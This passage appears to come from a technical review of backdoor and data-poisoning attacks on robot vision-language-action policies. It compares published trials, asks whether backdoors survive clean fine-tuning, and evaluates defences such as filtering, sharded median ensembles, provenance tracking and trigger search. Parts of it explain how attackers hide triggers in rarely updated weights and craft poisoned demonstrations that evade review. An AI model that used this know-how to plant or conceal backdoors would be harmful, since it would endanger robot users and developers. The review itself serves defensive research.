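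It is also unclear what the 20% measures. Xu and colleagues refer to a physical definition of success without giving it. *AttackVLA*, which shares several authors with the DropVLA paper, reports 20% in 200 trials with the same robot model, policy, poisoning rate and type of trigger. This looks like the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. *AttackVLA* describes the figure as the share of trials in which the arm stayed still throughout, but its pictures show the arm dropping a piece of fried chicken halfway through the task. Neither paper reports how often an unpoisoned policy would have met the criterion.

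### Redirecting a physical arm

*AttackVLA* also tests BackdoorVLA on a physical robot, using the blue cube and a phrase in the instruction together as the trigger. The team poisoned 4% of the data and trained two models, one to put the fried chicken in a bin and the other to put it on a plate. On average, the robot completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered trials and its normal task in 60% of trials without the trigger. In the example shown, the normal task was to put the chicken in the bin and the attacker's was to put it on the plate. The robot could start the same way and change only the destination, which is easier than finding and grasping a different object.

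Huang and colleagues ran a harder test on an AgileX PiPER, a six-joint arm. They trained one π0.5 policy on four tasks, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones per task. When an extra blue cup was in the scene, the attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction and stand the cup on a white plate, without grasping any object from the original task. They ran 20 trials per task with the cup and 20 without it. Their attacker controlled the training, so the result does not show what someone who only contributed the eight poisoned demonstrations could achieve.

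| Instructed task | Completed without the cup | Completed with the cup | Attacker's task completed | Neither completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Apple into bowl | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Cup into tray | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Two-step apple task | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Total | 48 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 26 of 80 |

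The blue cup disrupted 72 of the 80 instructed tasks, but the robot also failed 32 of 80 without it. An unpoisoned policy failed 30 of 80, so the backdoor did little visible damage to normal performance. The team did not test the unpoisoned policy with the cup present, so it is unclear how much an unexpected object on the table would have disrupted that policy. Such disruption can't explain the 46 runs in which the robot stood the cup on the plate, because doing so takes a sequence of suitable movements.

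The differences between tasks are less certain. The attacker's task succeeded in 40% of runs when the robot was told to put the apple in the bowl, and in 70% when it was told to do the two-step task. With 20 runs each, the 95% intervals of 22% to 61% and 48% to 85% overlap. The attacker's simple task does seem to have been easier for the robot than the two-step task, which it completed in only six of 20 runs without the trigger.

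The team describe the physical trigger only as a blue cup and do not say whether they optimised its surface pattern, as they did in simulation. An ordinary cup would be a more practical trigger than one with a computed design.

### A starting pose and a tampered base model

Guo and colleagues report the highest attack success rates on physical robots. They collected 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks on an SO-101 arm: placing a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. They poisoned 10% of each task's demonstrations and tested five policies. When the arm started from the trigger pose, the task failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of runs, depending on the task and policy. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies completed 78.6% to 97.1% of their tasks.

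As in their simulations, any failure counts as a success for the attack, and they did not test an unpoisoned policy from the trigger pose for comparison. Another experiment partly fills this gap. When they poisoned SmolVLA with random movements instead of reversed ones, the failure rate from the trigger pose was between 67.8% and 75.6%, compared with 88.9% to 92.4% for reversed movements. The pose alone can't explain this difference, so the poisoned labels evidently had some effect. But the experiment does not show how many of the other failures came from an awkward starting position.

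The team reports 100 trials per task, but a single set of 100 can't produce a rate such as 98.3%. They may have averaged several sets.

In INFUSE, the attacker tampers with a base model before publishing it, and the user then fine-tunes it on clean data. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (a different team from GoBA's) tested this on a Franka Research 3 arm with OpenVLA-OFT in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026). The robot had to knock an object over, cover one with a towel or put one in a box, and the trigger was another everyday object. The attack success rate, calculated with BadVLA's formula, averaged 79.8%.

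That percentage measures a fall from a success rate that was already very low. The poisoned robot completed an average of 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger and 5.3% with it. For the box task, the rate fell from 18% to 2%, which is 88.9% by the formula. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the robot failed most of its tasks even without it. An unpoisoned policy averaged only 29.3%, so the low success rate would not have revealed the backdoor.

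### The trials side by side

| Attack | Robot and policy | Attacker's access | Poisoned episodes | Physical trials | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, low dose | SO-101, SmolVLA | Data, plus a word in the instruction | 1 beside 320 clean | 90 triggered, 30 untriggered | Completed 6.7% of tasks |
| Trigger word, high dose | SO-101, SmolVLA | Data, plus a word in the instruction | 3 beside 320 clean | 90 triggered, 30 untriggered | Completed no tasks |
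| DropVLA | Franka, π0-fast | Data, plus an object in view | 4% | 200 | 20%, by an unstated criterion |
| BackdoorVLA | Franka, π0-fast | Data, plus an object and a phrase | 4% | 200 | Completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials |
| Redirection by Huang's team | PiPER, π0.5 | Control of training, plus an object in view | 2 beside 200 clean, per task | 80 triggered, 80 untriggered | Completed the attacker's task in 46 trials and failed the instructed one in 72 |
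| State Backdoor | SO-101, five policies | Data, plus control of the starting pose | 10 of 100, per task | 100 per task, as reported | Failed 89.5% to 98.3% of tasks |
| INFUSE | Franka Research 3, OpenVLA-OFT | Control of the base weights, plus an object in view | None in the user's data | Probably 100 per task and condition, since all the rates are whole percentages | 79.8% by BadVLA's formula |

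These percentages are not a reliable way to rank the attacks, because they can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the attack. The 80 triggered runs on the PiPER arm give 57.5% if only the attacker's task counts and 90% if any failure counts. BadVLA's formula would give about 81%, assuming that the blue cup has no effect on an unpoisoned policy. Under that formula, the attack on the PiPER arm scores almost the same as INFUSE, although INFUSE only had to make the robot fail.

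The robot's ordinary failures also affect the scores. *AttackVLA* tests a printed patch on a physical robot, meant to disrupt a policy without any poisoned data, and reports a 42.5% success rate for the patch because the robot failed that often. But BackdoorVLA's policy on the same arm failed 40% of its normal tasks with no trigger present. Unless the policy in the patch test was much more reliable, the patch may have had very little effect.

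### Why physical and simulated results differ

Much of the gap in attack success between simulation and hardware may come from the robot rather than the backdoor. With π0.5, Huang and colleagues' attack completed its target in 80.3% of simulated runs and 57.5% of physical ones, while the same policies completed 93.2% of their normal tasks in simulation and 60.0% on the real arm. Relative to normal performance, the attack did slightly better on hardware. BackdoorVLA reports a similar pattern with π0-fast. Its attack succeeded 48.2% of the time in simulation and 50% on the Franka, compared with 75.5% and 60% for normal tasks. The tasks differed, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that a redirected robot fails largely for the same reasons as a normal one, such as a poor grasp. If so, a more capable robot would also be better at the attacker's task.

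Visual triggers may also lose some of their effect outside the simulator. Guo and colleagues ran their own versions of two visual-trigger attacks, BadVLA and TrojanRobot. In most of their simulated tests, the triggered robot failed more than 80% of the time. On the physical arm, the failure rates were 54.4% to 76.2% for BadVLA and 35.8% to 71.2% for TrojanRobot. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in what the cameras saw. Their own trigger, the arm's starting pose, scored higher on the physical arm than in simulation. This comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they may have tuned the rival attacks less carefully than their own, and the physical tasks differed from those in LIBERO.

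A laboratory trial can also make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. Bühler and Schutera tested their robot on the bench where they had recorded the demonstrations, and made the poisoned episodes from their own clean ones. The other data-poisoning trials also appear to have used clean and poisoned episodes from the same robot and setting. Someone who contributes to a shared dataset usually works in a different room, with different cameras and a differently calibrated arm. None of these trials tested whether poisoned demonstrations from one laboratory can plant a backdoor that works on a robot in another. A trigger word might transfer better than a trigger object because it is the same in any room, but the policy would still have to respond to it in a scene that the poisoned episodes never showed.

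## Whether the hidden behaviour survives further fine-tuning

People who download a robot policy usually fine-tune it on demonstrations from their own robot. In the one-feature policy, this fine-tuning does not remove the backdoor, because clean examples never change b, the weight on the trigger, however long the downloader trains.

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step, could still weaken the backdoor in a real policy. With a step size η and a decay rate λ, a fraction e^(−ηλT) of b remains after T steps. If η is 0.0005 and λ is 0.01, 5,000 steps remove only about 2.5% of b. Fine-tuning could also weaken the backdoor by changing the weights that detect the trigger, since a real policy also uses them for ordinary objects. How much this matters has to be measured, and the two main experiments give conflicting results.

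### How BadVLA works and why it might persist

BadVLA is a two-stage attack for someone who controls the training. In the first stage, the attacker trains only the part of the model that turns images into internal features. This keeps the features of normal images close to those of an untouched copy, but pushes the features of the same images away when they contain the trigger. The cosine similarity between features with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21. In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations.

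The attacker never teaches the robot a wrong action. The rest of the model learns to act only on normal features, and the trigger makes it receive features unlike any it was trained on. The arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails. On LIBERO, the average attack success rate was 98.3% with a block of pixels as the trigger, 97.8% with a mug and 96.1% with a red stick. Without the trigger, the robot completed at least 93.3% of its tasks in every suite.

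*BadVLA* also tests persistence by taking four backdoored OpenVLA models, each trained on one LIBERO suite, and fine-tuning them on the other suites. Before this fine-tuning, the models could not complete any of the new tasks. Afterwards, they completed 70.0% to 100% of them without the trigger. Attack success on the new suites ranged from 71.2% to 100% and averaged 93%.

The lowest of these scores, 71.2%, comes from a policy that completed only 70.0% of its new tasks without the trigger. The formula also lowers the score when a policy does badly without the trigger, so the 71.2% is not a sign that the backdoor had weakened. Every score in the test matches what the formula would give if the triggered robot completed no tasks. Taken at face value, the scores indicate that fine-tuning had no effect on the backdoor.

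### Why a second team found the opposite

Zhou and colleagues, who developed INFUSE, got a very different result when they tested BadVLA. They planted it in an OpenVLA model trained on 90 other LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned the model on clean data from each of the four usual suites. After fine-tuning, BadVLA's attack success rate averaged only 31.7%.

| | Test in *BadVLA* | Test by Zhou and colleagues |
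|---|---|---|
| Model that received the backdoor | OpenVLA trained on one suite | OpenVLA trained on 90 other tasks |
| Clean data used afterwards | A different suite | One of the four suites |
| Trigger | Apparently a block of pixels | Probably an everyday object |
| Tasks completed without the trigger | 70.0% to 100% | 75.5% to 95.5% |
| Tasks completed with the trigger | Almost none | 54.0% to 67.8% |
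| Average attack success | 93% | 31.7% |

The amount of fine-tuning is hard to compare because neither paper's main text gives the number of steps. But BadVLA fine-tuned the policies for long enough to teach them new tasks, so too little fine-tuning can't explain its result.

The choice of layers is a more plausible explanation. If the later fine-tuning froze the image-processing part of the model, as the attack's second stage did, it could not alter the features that carry the backdoor. *BadVLA* does not specify which layers the later fine-tuning changed, but Zhou and colleagues object that the attack relies on influencing the user's fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.

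One weakness of this explanation is that, by the INFUSE team's own measurements, ordinary fine-tuning changes the image-processing part very little even when it is not frozen. It is unclear why such small changes would undo most of BadVLA's effect. The different triggers and starting models may also have mattered, as may how carefully each team tuned the attack. Fine-tuning the same backdoored checkpoint with and without the image-processing part frozen would help show whether freezing explains the difference.

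Even the lower result offers little reassurance to someone who downloads a policy. On the Spatial suite, the fine-tuned robot completed 92.4% of its tasks without the trigger and 54.0% with it. On π0.5, BadVLA's average attack success after clean fine-tuning was 45.2%, and on the Goal suite the trigger still cut task success from 89.8% to 20.4%. Zhou and colleagues' own figures show that a good deal of the effect can remain, although they describe such backdoors as easily erased.

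### An attack designed to survive

INFUSE tampers with a base model before its release, placing the hidden behaviour in parts that later training barely changes. After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, its average attack success rate was 95.3% with OpenVLA and 85.9% with π0.5. The OpenVLA robot completed 92.2% to 98.0% of its tasks without the trigger and at most 5.4% with it.

The team also tested INFUSE with SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv, a simulator for evaluating policies meant for real robots. This time they did the clean fine-tuning on a separate robot dataset, Bridge, and attack success averaged 91.7%. That average is less informative than it looks, because even an unattacked policy completed only 16.7% to 29.2% of runs on three of the four tasks. The fourth task, putting an aubergine in a basket, is much better evidence because task success fell from 96.0% without the trigger to zero with it.

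Attack success after clean fine-tuning averaged 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues trained the backdoor into all of OpenVLA's parameters, but only 10.8% when they trained it into just the parts that fine-tuning changes most. A downloader's fine-tuning can therefore remove most of a backdoor if it happens to change the weights that hold it, but an attacker who controls the base model can avoid those weights.

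*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced the INFUSE attack to test a runtime defence. After clean fine-tuning, with the defence switched off, the robot completed none of its 500 triggered runs in any of the four LIBERO suites. Without the trigger, it completed 92.6% to 98.0%. The reproduction followed the published INFUSE procedure, so it confirms that the result is repeatable but does not show that the attack survives every kind of fine-tuning.

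Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about the version of ATAAT in which the attacker controls the training. This version stores the backdoor in parameters that were almost inactive, and the researchers expect later clean training to update mainly the active ones. That is a reason to expect the backdoor to persist, but a new task might well use parameters that the old tasks did not need.

### What more steps achieved

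BadVLA and INFUSE only have to make the robot fail, but a backdoor that directs a whole task might be more fragile, since fine-tuning could disrupt any stage of the task. Huang and colleagues tested this with their redirection attack on OpenVLA-OFT. They continued training the backdoored policy on clean data only, for 1,000 or 5,000 steps, then ran 500 trials with the trigger and 500 without it.

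| Clean fine-tuning | Clean success | Target success | Target success divided by clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |

The first 1,000 steps weakened the backdoor but barely affected normal performance. The next 4,000 reduced both success rates in about the same proportion, so they seem to have made the robot slightly worse at everything instead of removing the backdoor. Huang and colleagues also suspect that part of the fall in target success reflects a general loss of skill. The further drop from 77.4% to 73.4% could also be chance, since the 95% margin of error on that difference is about five percentage points.

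The five-point fall in clean success is a reason for caution. Further training on good demonstrations normally maintains or improves a policy's performance, so the fall suggests that the training settings were not ideal. A downloader who chose better settings might get a different result, in either direction. The test also covers only one policy and one suite, and its 5,000 steps are a quarter of the 20,000 that the attackers used to adapt the policy.

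### Backdoors planted by data alone

BadVLA, INFUSE and the redirection attack all require the attacker to control training. Their results are relevant to a downloader who distrusts the publisher of a checkpoint. They are much less informative about a checkpoint from an honest developer who unknowingly trained on a stranger's poisoned demonstrations, because the stranger could not choose which weights would store the backdoor.

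The evidence on this case is weak. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues included a simple data-poisoning attack that paired a fixed patch in the image with a malicious action. After clean fine-tuning, its average success rate was 7.8%. The attack is crude, so its result may not hold for better ones such as DropVLA or GoBA. A similar comparison attack in *BadVLA*, which used random action labels, left a policy that could not complete any tasks, so there was no working backdoor for fine-tuning to remove.

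The 42.2% result for a backdoor spread across all parameters may be a closer comparison. In that experiment, the model simply learned to imitate a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations, much as it would in an honest developer's training run. But the attacker could choose how much weight the training gave the poisoned demonstrations, which a contributor cannot do directly.

Guo and colleagues care about persistence for a different reason. They propose their starting-pose backdoor as a watermark that a dataset's owner could use to check whether someone had trained a policy on their recordings, and they examine how fine-tuning affects it. They count the watermark as recognised if the policy responds more strongly to the true pose than to other candidate poses, which happened 97.3% of the time in their main test. A policy could still pass that check after fine-tuning had made the backdoor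 too weak for an attack, which has to stop the robot from doing its task.

In pretraining experiments on language models by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor planted only through poisoned text survived later clean training. This gives some reason for concern about robot policies, but it is unclear whether a backdoor planted only through a few poisoned demonstrations would also survive a downloader's fine-tuning.

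A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could start with a policy like the SmolVLA model that Bühler and Schutera disabled with three poisoned episodes, continue training it on clean episodes, and run triggered trials at regular intervals. They would need to put an unpoisoned copy through the same training and trials, because the trigger word disrupted that robot even without poisoning.

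Whether the backdoor survives might depend on which parts of the model the original developer trained. If they trained only the component that generates actions, as is usual with SmolVLA, the backdoor must be in that component, and a downloader who trains the same component would be changing the weights that hold it. If the original developer trained the whole model and the downloader trains only the action component, much of the backdoor could be in weights that the downloader leaves unchanged.

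### Length, variety and the choice of weights

A single layer of a network helps to show what different kinds of fine-tuning might change. Let W be the layer's weights and u the direction in its input that signals the trigger. Each training example with input x changes W by −η·g·xᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. After fine-tuning, the layer's response to the trigger has changed by

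ΔW·u = −η Σ g (x·u)

where x·u measures how much a clean example resembles the trigger, as this layer represents it. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the trigger, every x·u is zero and the response does not change. This is the same result as in the one-feature policy, but it now covers partial resemblance as well.

Longer training adds more terms to the sum, but g shrinks as the policy fits the clean data, so each extra step tends to have less effect. That would be consistent with the recovery test, where nearly all of the selective weakening happened in the first 1,000 steps.

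More varied data could help by making x·u larger. Demonstrations that pair many unrelated objects, marks and phrasings with the correct actions are more likely to contain something that resembles the trigger. The extreme case is data that contain the trigger itself. *TMT* reports that retraining on matched scenes with and without the trigger, using the correct actions for both, raised task success in triggered runs from almost nothing to more than 92%. But a downloader who doesn't know the trigger cannot build such a dataset, and there may be too many possible objects and words to cover it by chance.

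Full fine-tuning lets the downloader change every layer, including any that hold the backdoor. It still does little to the backdoor in a layer where clean inputs don't resemble the trigger, so training more weights may not remove more of it. In a LoRA adapter, by contrast, the matrix A normally starts with random values, so the adapter's added response, BA·u, can change even if no clean example resembles the trigger. That could disturb a backdoor by accident, but there is no reason to expect it to do so reliably. The results above do not compare the two methods on the same backdoored checkpoint.

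Adapters leave the base model's weights unchanged, so if those weights contain a backdoor, it returns at full strength when someone removes or replaces the adapter.

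## Screening demonstrations before training

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, so developers have good reason to check demonstrations for poisoning before training on them. How easy poisoned demonstrations are to find depends mostly on how the attacker made them.

### What a reviewer might notice

| Attack | How the attacker makes an episode | What a reviewer might notice |
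|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, Bühler and Schutera | Repeats one frame and one command, and adds an odd word | A frozen video, and a command the arm never follows |
| DropVLA, Xu and colleagues | Adds a mark to a clean recording and changes the gripper command | A mark with no purpose, and a gripper that stays shut when told to open |
| State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues | Changes the starting pose and reverses the actions | An arm that moves one way while its commands point the other |
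| GoBA, Zhou and colleagues | Steers the robot through a different task | An unexplained object, and a robot that ignores its instruction |

The first three leave contradictions that a short script could probably find by comparing each command with what the arm did next. Two of them also reuse existing recordings, so a search for near-duplicates might turn up the same images paired with different actions.

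GoBA's episodes would pass both checks, so someone has to compare the video with the instruction. A vision-language model could make the first comparison. It could instead rewrite the instruction to match what the robot did, which might turn the episode into an accurate demonstration of another task, though this is untested.

A clean-label attack is harder to spot because every recorded action is correct. The attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, only where the demonstrator was already doing what the attacker wants, so the policy learns to link the trigger with that action. A reviewer would have to notice the trigger itself. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested such attacks on behaviour cloning. Showing the trigger at well-chosen moments did significantly more damage than randomised attacks.

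### How many episodes to review

Suppose a reviewer picks episodes at random and recognises every poisoned one. If a dataset of N episodes contains m poisoned ones and the reviewer watches n, the chance of missing them all is about

(1 − n/N)^m

A reviewer has to watch a share of about 1 − 0.05^(1/m) of the episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of m poisoned ones. For a given m, this share is about the same whatever the size of the dataset.

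| Poisoned episodes | Total episodes | Episodes to review | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 323 | 204 | 63% |
| 5 | 500 | 225 | 45% |
| 229 | 22,900 | about 300 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 22,900 | about 14,460 | 63% |

Reviewing only a sample of episodes saves little time when the dataset is small. The 323 episodes in Bühler and Schutera's largest training set take about 80 minutes in total to watch at normal speed, so the developer might as well watch them all.

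How useful sampling is for a large dataset depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned episodes or a fixed share, which is still unclear for robot policies. If an attacker has to poison 1% of SmolVLA's community data, a reviewer can expect to find a poisoned episode in under an hour and a half of video. If three episodes are enough, the reviewer would have to watch about 60 hours to expect the same.

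A reviewer who finds one poisoned episode still has to find any others. If the dataset records who contributed each episode, the reviewer can check everything else from the same source. Sampling by source from the start also helps. SmolVLA's community data came from 481 datasets, so watching one episode from each would be certain to expose an attacker who had altered a whole dataset. An attacker who poisoned only three episodes in a dataset of 48 would be harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to watch 30 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

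Reviewers also miss some poisoned episodes. One who recognises only half of them needs to watch about 600 episodes from the large collection, instead of 300, to have the same chance of catching one. If three of 323 episodes are poisoned, that reviewer has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one after watching them all. This assumes independent mistakes, but someone who overlooks one poisoned episode will probably overlook others made the same way, so the real chance is probably lower.

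### Filters designed for image classifiers

Researchers developed automatic filters for poisoned data years before the attacks on VLA models. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a network on the suspect data and record its internal representation R(xᵢ) of each example. Within each class, they subtract the average R̄, find the direction v in which the representations vary most, and give each example the score

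τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defence removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as few as 250 poisoned images planted a working backdoor. The filter removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them, and retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

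*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which divides the network's responses to each class into two clusters. Clean classes split roughly in half. When an attacker had poisoned p% of a class, one cluster contained about p% of its examples, so an unusually small cluster is suspicious.

Both methods need class labels. If an attacker labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the image stands out among the genuine speed-limit signs. Robot actions are lists of continuous numbers, and few frames share exactly the same ones, so the actions don't sort frames into groups where a poisoned frame would stand out. If the developer treats the whole dataset as one group, the greatest variation will probably be between tasks or stages of a task, and the filter may flag rare but clean data.

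One way to adapt the idea is to compare each action aᵢ with the actions other contributors took in similar situations:

rᵢ = ‖aᵢ − median action in the k most similar frames‖

A high score means someone did something unusual in a familiar scene. The similar frames used for comparison have to come from other contributors, because the next frame of a poisoned episode usually has the same wrong action. The developer should also look at each episode's highest scores, since an average could hide a brief change. Even then, the filter would flag honest differences in technique and miss clean-label attacks.

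Poisoned data is harder to filter out when there is less of it. Tran and colleagues prove that their filter can separate poisoned from clean examples if the two groups' average representations are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the poisoned share and σ is an upper limit on the spread within each group. The required gap is about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 25σ when three episodes in 323 are. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work with smaller gaps, but the trend favours an attacker who needs only a few episodes.

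Filters can also miss poisoned examples when there are many of them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures filter on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which class to check. The filter was set to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned ones, probably because their representations so closely resembled those of clean images.

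The closest test on a robot policy comes from Chen and colleagues, who developed ATAAT. They adapted activation clustering to a VLA model and report that it reduced attack success on LIBERO's Spatial suite from 83.5% to 27.1%. The false-positive rate is unclear because their table gives 18.4%, while their text implies 62.5%. They describe the method as clustering the model's internal representations, which could mean filtering training data or checking inputs while the robot runs. If used to filter training data, it would discard either about a fifth or nearly two-thirds of the good demonstrations, depending on which rate is correct.

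*When Attention Betrays* (2026), which proposes a run-time defence, argues that defences applied during training are often impractical for VLA models because they require too much computing power. That may be true of the largest models, but Bühler and Schutera ran their SmolVLA experiments on a workstation with one consumer graphics card, and a developer with a similar setup could probably train the model twice.

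### Scores for demonstration quality

Roboticists have developed their own filters to remove clumsy or unhelpful demonstrations. These filters already handle continuous actions, which makes them attractive as a defence, but none of the three discussed here appears to have been tested against deliberate poisoning.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score each demonstration by how much it contributes to the mutual information between states S and actions A:

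I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score favours datasets whose actions are varied but predictable from what the robot observes. The method compresses states and action chunks into short codes, estimates the information from nearby examples and averages the result over each episode. It separated good demonstrations from poor ones in line with human ratings, and filtering the data improved policies on the RoboMimic benchmark by 5% to 10%.

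The method assumes that every demonstration completes the intended task, an assumption an attacker would violate. A smooth recording of the wrong task could score well. A frozen episode might too, because its frames are identical and all have the same action, so the action is perfectly predictable.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a robot would succeed more often if training gave a particular demonstration less weight. The method runs the trained policy, records its successes and failures, and uses influence functions to make the estimate without retraining. An influence function approximates how a small change in the weight of one training example would change the finished model.

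One CUPID experiment resembles an accidental backdoor. A robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, the horizontal pull mostly appeared with a white background, and the policy learned to respond to the background. It succeeded in 44% of trials with a white background. After CUPID removed the misleading demonstrations, a retrained policy succeeded in 84%.

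CUPID could find the cause because the misleading background was present when the robot failed. A developer testing for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so the robot succeeds in tests without it and the poisoned demonstrations look harmless. Tran and colleagues made the same objection to influence functions in 2018. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores demonstrations by how much they reduce the error on a small set of good examples, and it has the same problem unless those examples happen to contain the trigger.

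CUPID might be more useful after an incident. If a robot failed while an unusual object was in view, the developer could recreate the scene and trace the failure to particular demonstrations. Agia and colleagues did not test this on planted backdoors. The calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy, but they found that data filtered with small policies improved the much larger π0, so the developer could use a small policy for the search.

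### Limiting what one contributor can change

A developer can also limit the damage without identifying any poisoned episodes. The developer divides the data into k shards, keeping each contributor's episodes together, and trains a separate policy on each shard. At every step, the robot executes the median of the policies' predictions for each action coordinate.

As long as fewer than half of the shards contain poison, the median stays within the range of the clean policies' actions. The median could exceed every clean prediction only if it and all the values above it came from poisoned policies, and those values make up more than half of the total. For the same reason, the median can't fall below every clean prediction.

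Suppose three clean policies command gripper moves of 9, 10 and 12 millimetres to the right, and two poisoned ones command moves of 50 millimetres to the left. The median is 9 millimetres to the right, while the mean is 13.8 millimetres to the left. If a third policy were poisoned too, the median would be 50 millimetres to the left. When the developer keeps each contributor's episodes in one shard, a contributor with hundreds of bad episodes still controls only one policy. If the developer scattered the episodes at random, three bad ones could reach three shards.

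However, the range can be wide. If some clean policies go left around an obstacle and others go right, a value between them might steer the robot into it. Poison can also push the median towards the edge of the range, and small shifts can add up over an action chunk, as in SilentDrift. The method also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the base model, which all the policies share.

Five policies need five training runs and five predictions at every step, and each learns from less data. Splitting 50 demonstrations five ways leaves ten per policy. SmolVLA's community collection is much better suited to this approach, since splitting it into 50 shards would still leave about 458 episodes in each.

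*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved similar guarantees for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded trajectories that include rewards. The policies choose among a few discrete actions, so COPA combines their choices by vote instead of taking a median. Adding one poisoned trajectory can affect only one policy, so it can move at most one vote from the winning action to the runner-up. If 50 policies vote 40 to 10, adding up to 14 poisoned trajectories cannot change the outcome.

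With 50 policies, the average decision could withstand about 17 poisoned trajectories in Freeway, a simple road-crossing game, but about two in Breakout, where the player has to keep changing direction. Even Freeway's safest decisions could withstand poison in no more than 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories. Simple voting also reduced the average Breakout score from 97.6 to 60.3, although scores varied widely. A version that pools votes over several steps took 31 times as long to run as a single policy in Freeway and 54 times as long in Breakout.

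*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy instead. The method adds noise during training so that no small group of trajectories can change the policy much. On Freeway, it guarantees that performance falls by less than half with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

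The percentages exaggerate the difference between the two guarantees. Liu, Cullen and colleagues used 976 Freeway trajectories. COPA's 0.008% must refer to its own much larger dataset, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory. The first guarantee covers about 70 trajectories and COPA's covers about 10.

The noise-based method also works with continuous actions. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the noise reduced the average reward from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5. But the guarantee there covers only the average reward, which a backdoor barely affects if its trigger almost never appears. Guarantees about individual actions are more relevant to backdoors because they also apply when the trigger is in view, but Liu, Cullen and colleagues give those only for discrete actions. Neither team tested policies trained to imitate robot demonstrations.

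### Records of where episodes came from

Both the review by source and the split into shards depend on knowing who supplied each episode. Bühler and Schutera recommend making provenance, the record of where data came from, a central concern in open robotics. They also suggest auditing datasets and checking recorded movements for anomalies. Xu and colleagues also propose tracking provenance, and they add a filter that removes or gives less weight to rare or near-duplicate episodes with too many safety-critical actions at critical moments. Neither team tested its proposals.

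The near-duplicate check suits attacks that alter existing recordings, but removing rare episodes could do harm. In another experiment by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin, and the rest showed picking it up. When the team secretly changed how the bin's weight was distributed, sliding stopped working and the robot needed the less common pick-up demonstrations.

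A provenance record lets a developer withdraw everything from a source after finding one bad episode, provided that the contributor's identity stays attached to each episode when people merge datasets. It can't show that a contributor is honest. Account names are weak identification because one person can open several accounts. If a developer randomly assigns accounts to five shards, an attacker with three accounts has a 48% chance of reaching three different shards, which is enough to control the median.

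## Detecting and removing hidden behaviour in a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished policy often can't screen the demonstrations it was trained on, because the publisher may have released only the weights. They can still examine the checkpoint before using it, monitor the model while the robot works, or change the weights to remove a backdoor. Examining a checkpoint means searching for a trigger that could be almost anything. Monitoring avoids that search but leaves very little time to react once the trigger appears. A repair has to remove the backdoor without damaging the robot's normal skills. Most research on these defences for robot policies has so far concerned monitoring.

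### Examining a checkpoint before use

One way to examine a model is trigger reconstruction, which researchers developed for image classifiers. The defender searches for a small change to ordinary images that makes the classifier give the same wrong label every time. If a very small change is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

A robot policy has no labels, and the right action changes at every step. In *TabVLA*, Xu and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the suspect policy with a clean one. The defender searches for a change to the image that makes their actions differ as much as possible, measured by

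D = (1/d) Σⱼ (aⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here aⱼ and cⱼ are the suspect and clean policies' values for the j-th of d action coordinates. Penalties keep the change small, faint and compact. The search follows gradients from the actions back to the pixels, but many VLA models pick each action value from a fixed list, which blocks the gradient. The team replaced this choice with a weighted average of the listed values.

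Their preliminary trials did not produce stable reconstructions, and they leave open whether the implementation or the approach was at fault. The method also needs a clean policy for the same tasks, and a defender who has one could use that policy instead. Two clean policies will sometimes disagree, and a specially designed patch can disrupt a policy that has no backdoor, so a large D would be weak evidence of a backdoor. Finding a trigger word or an unusual starting pose would need a separate search.

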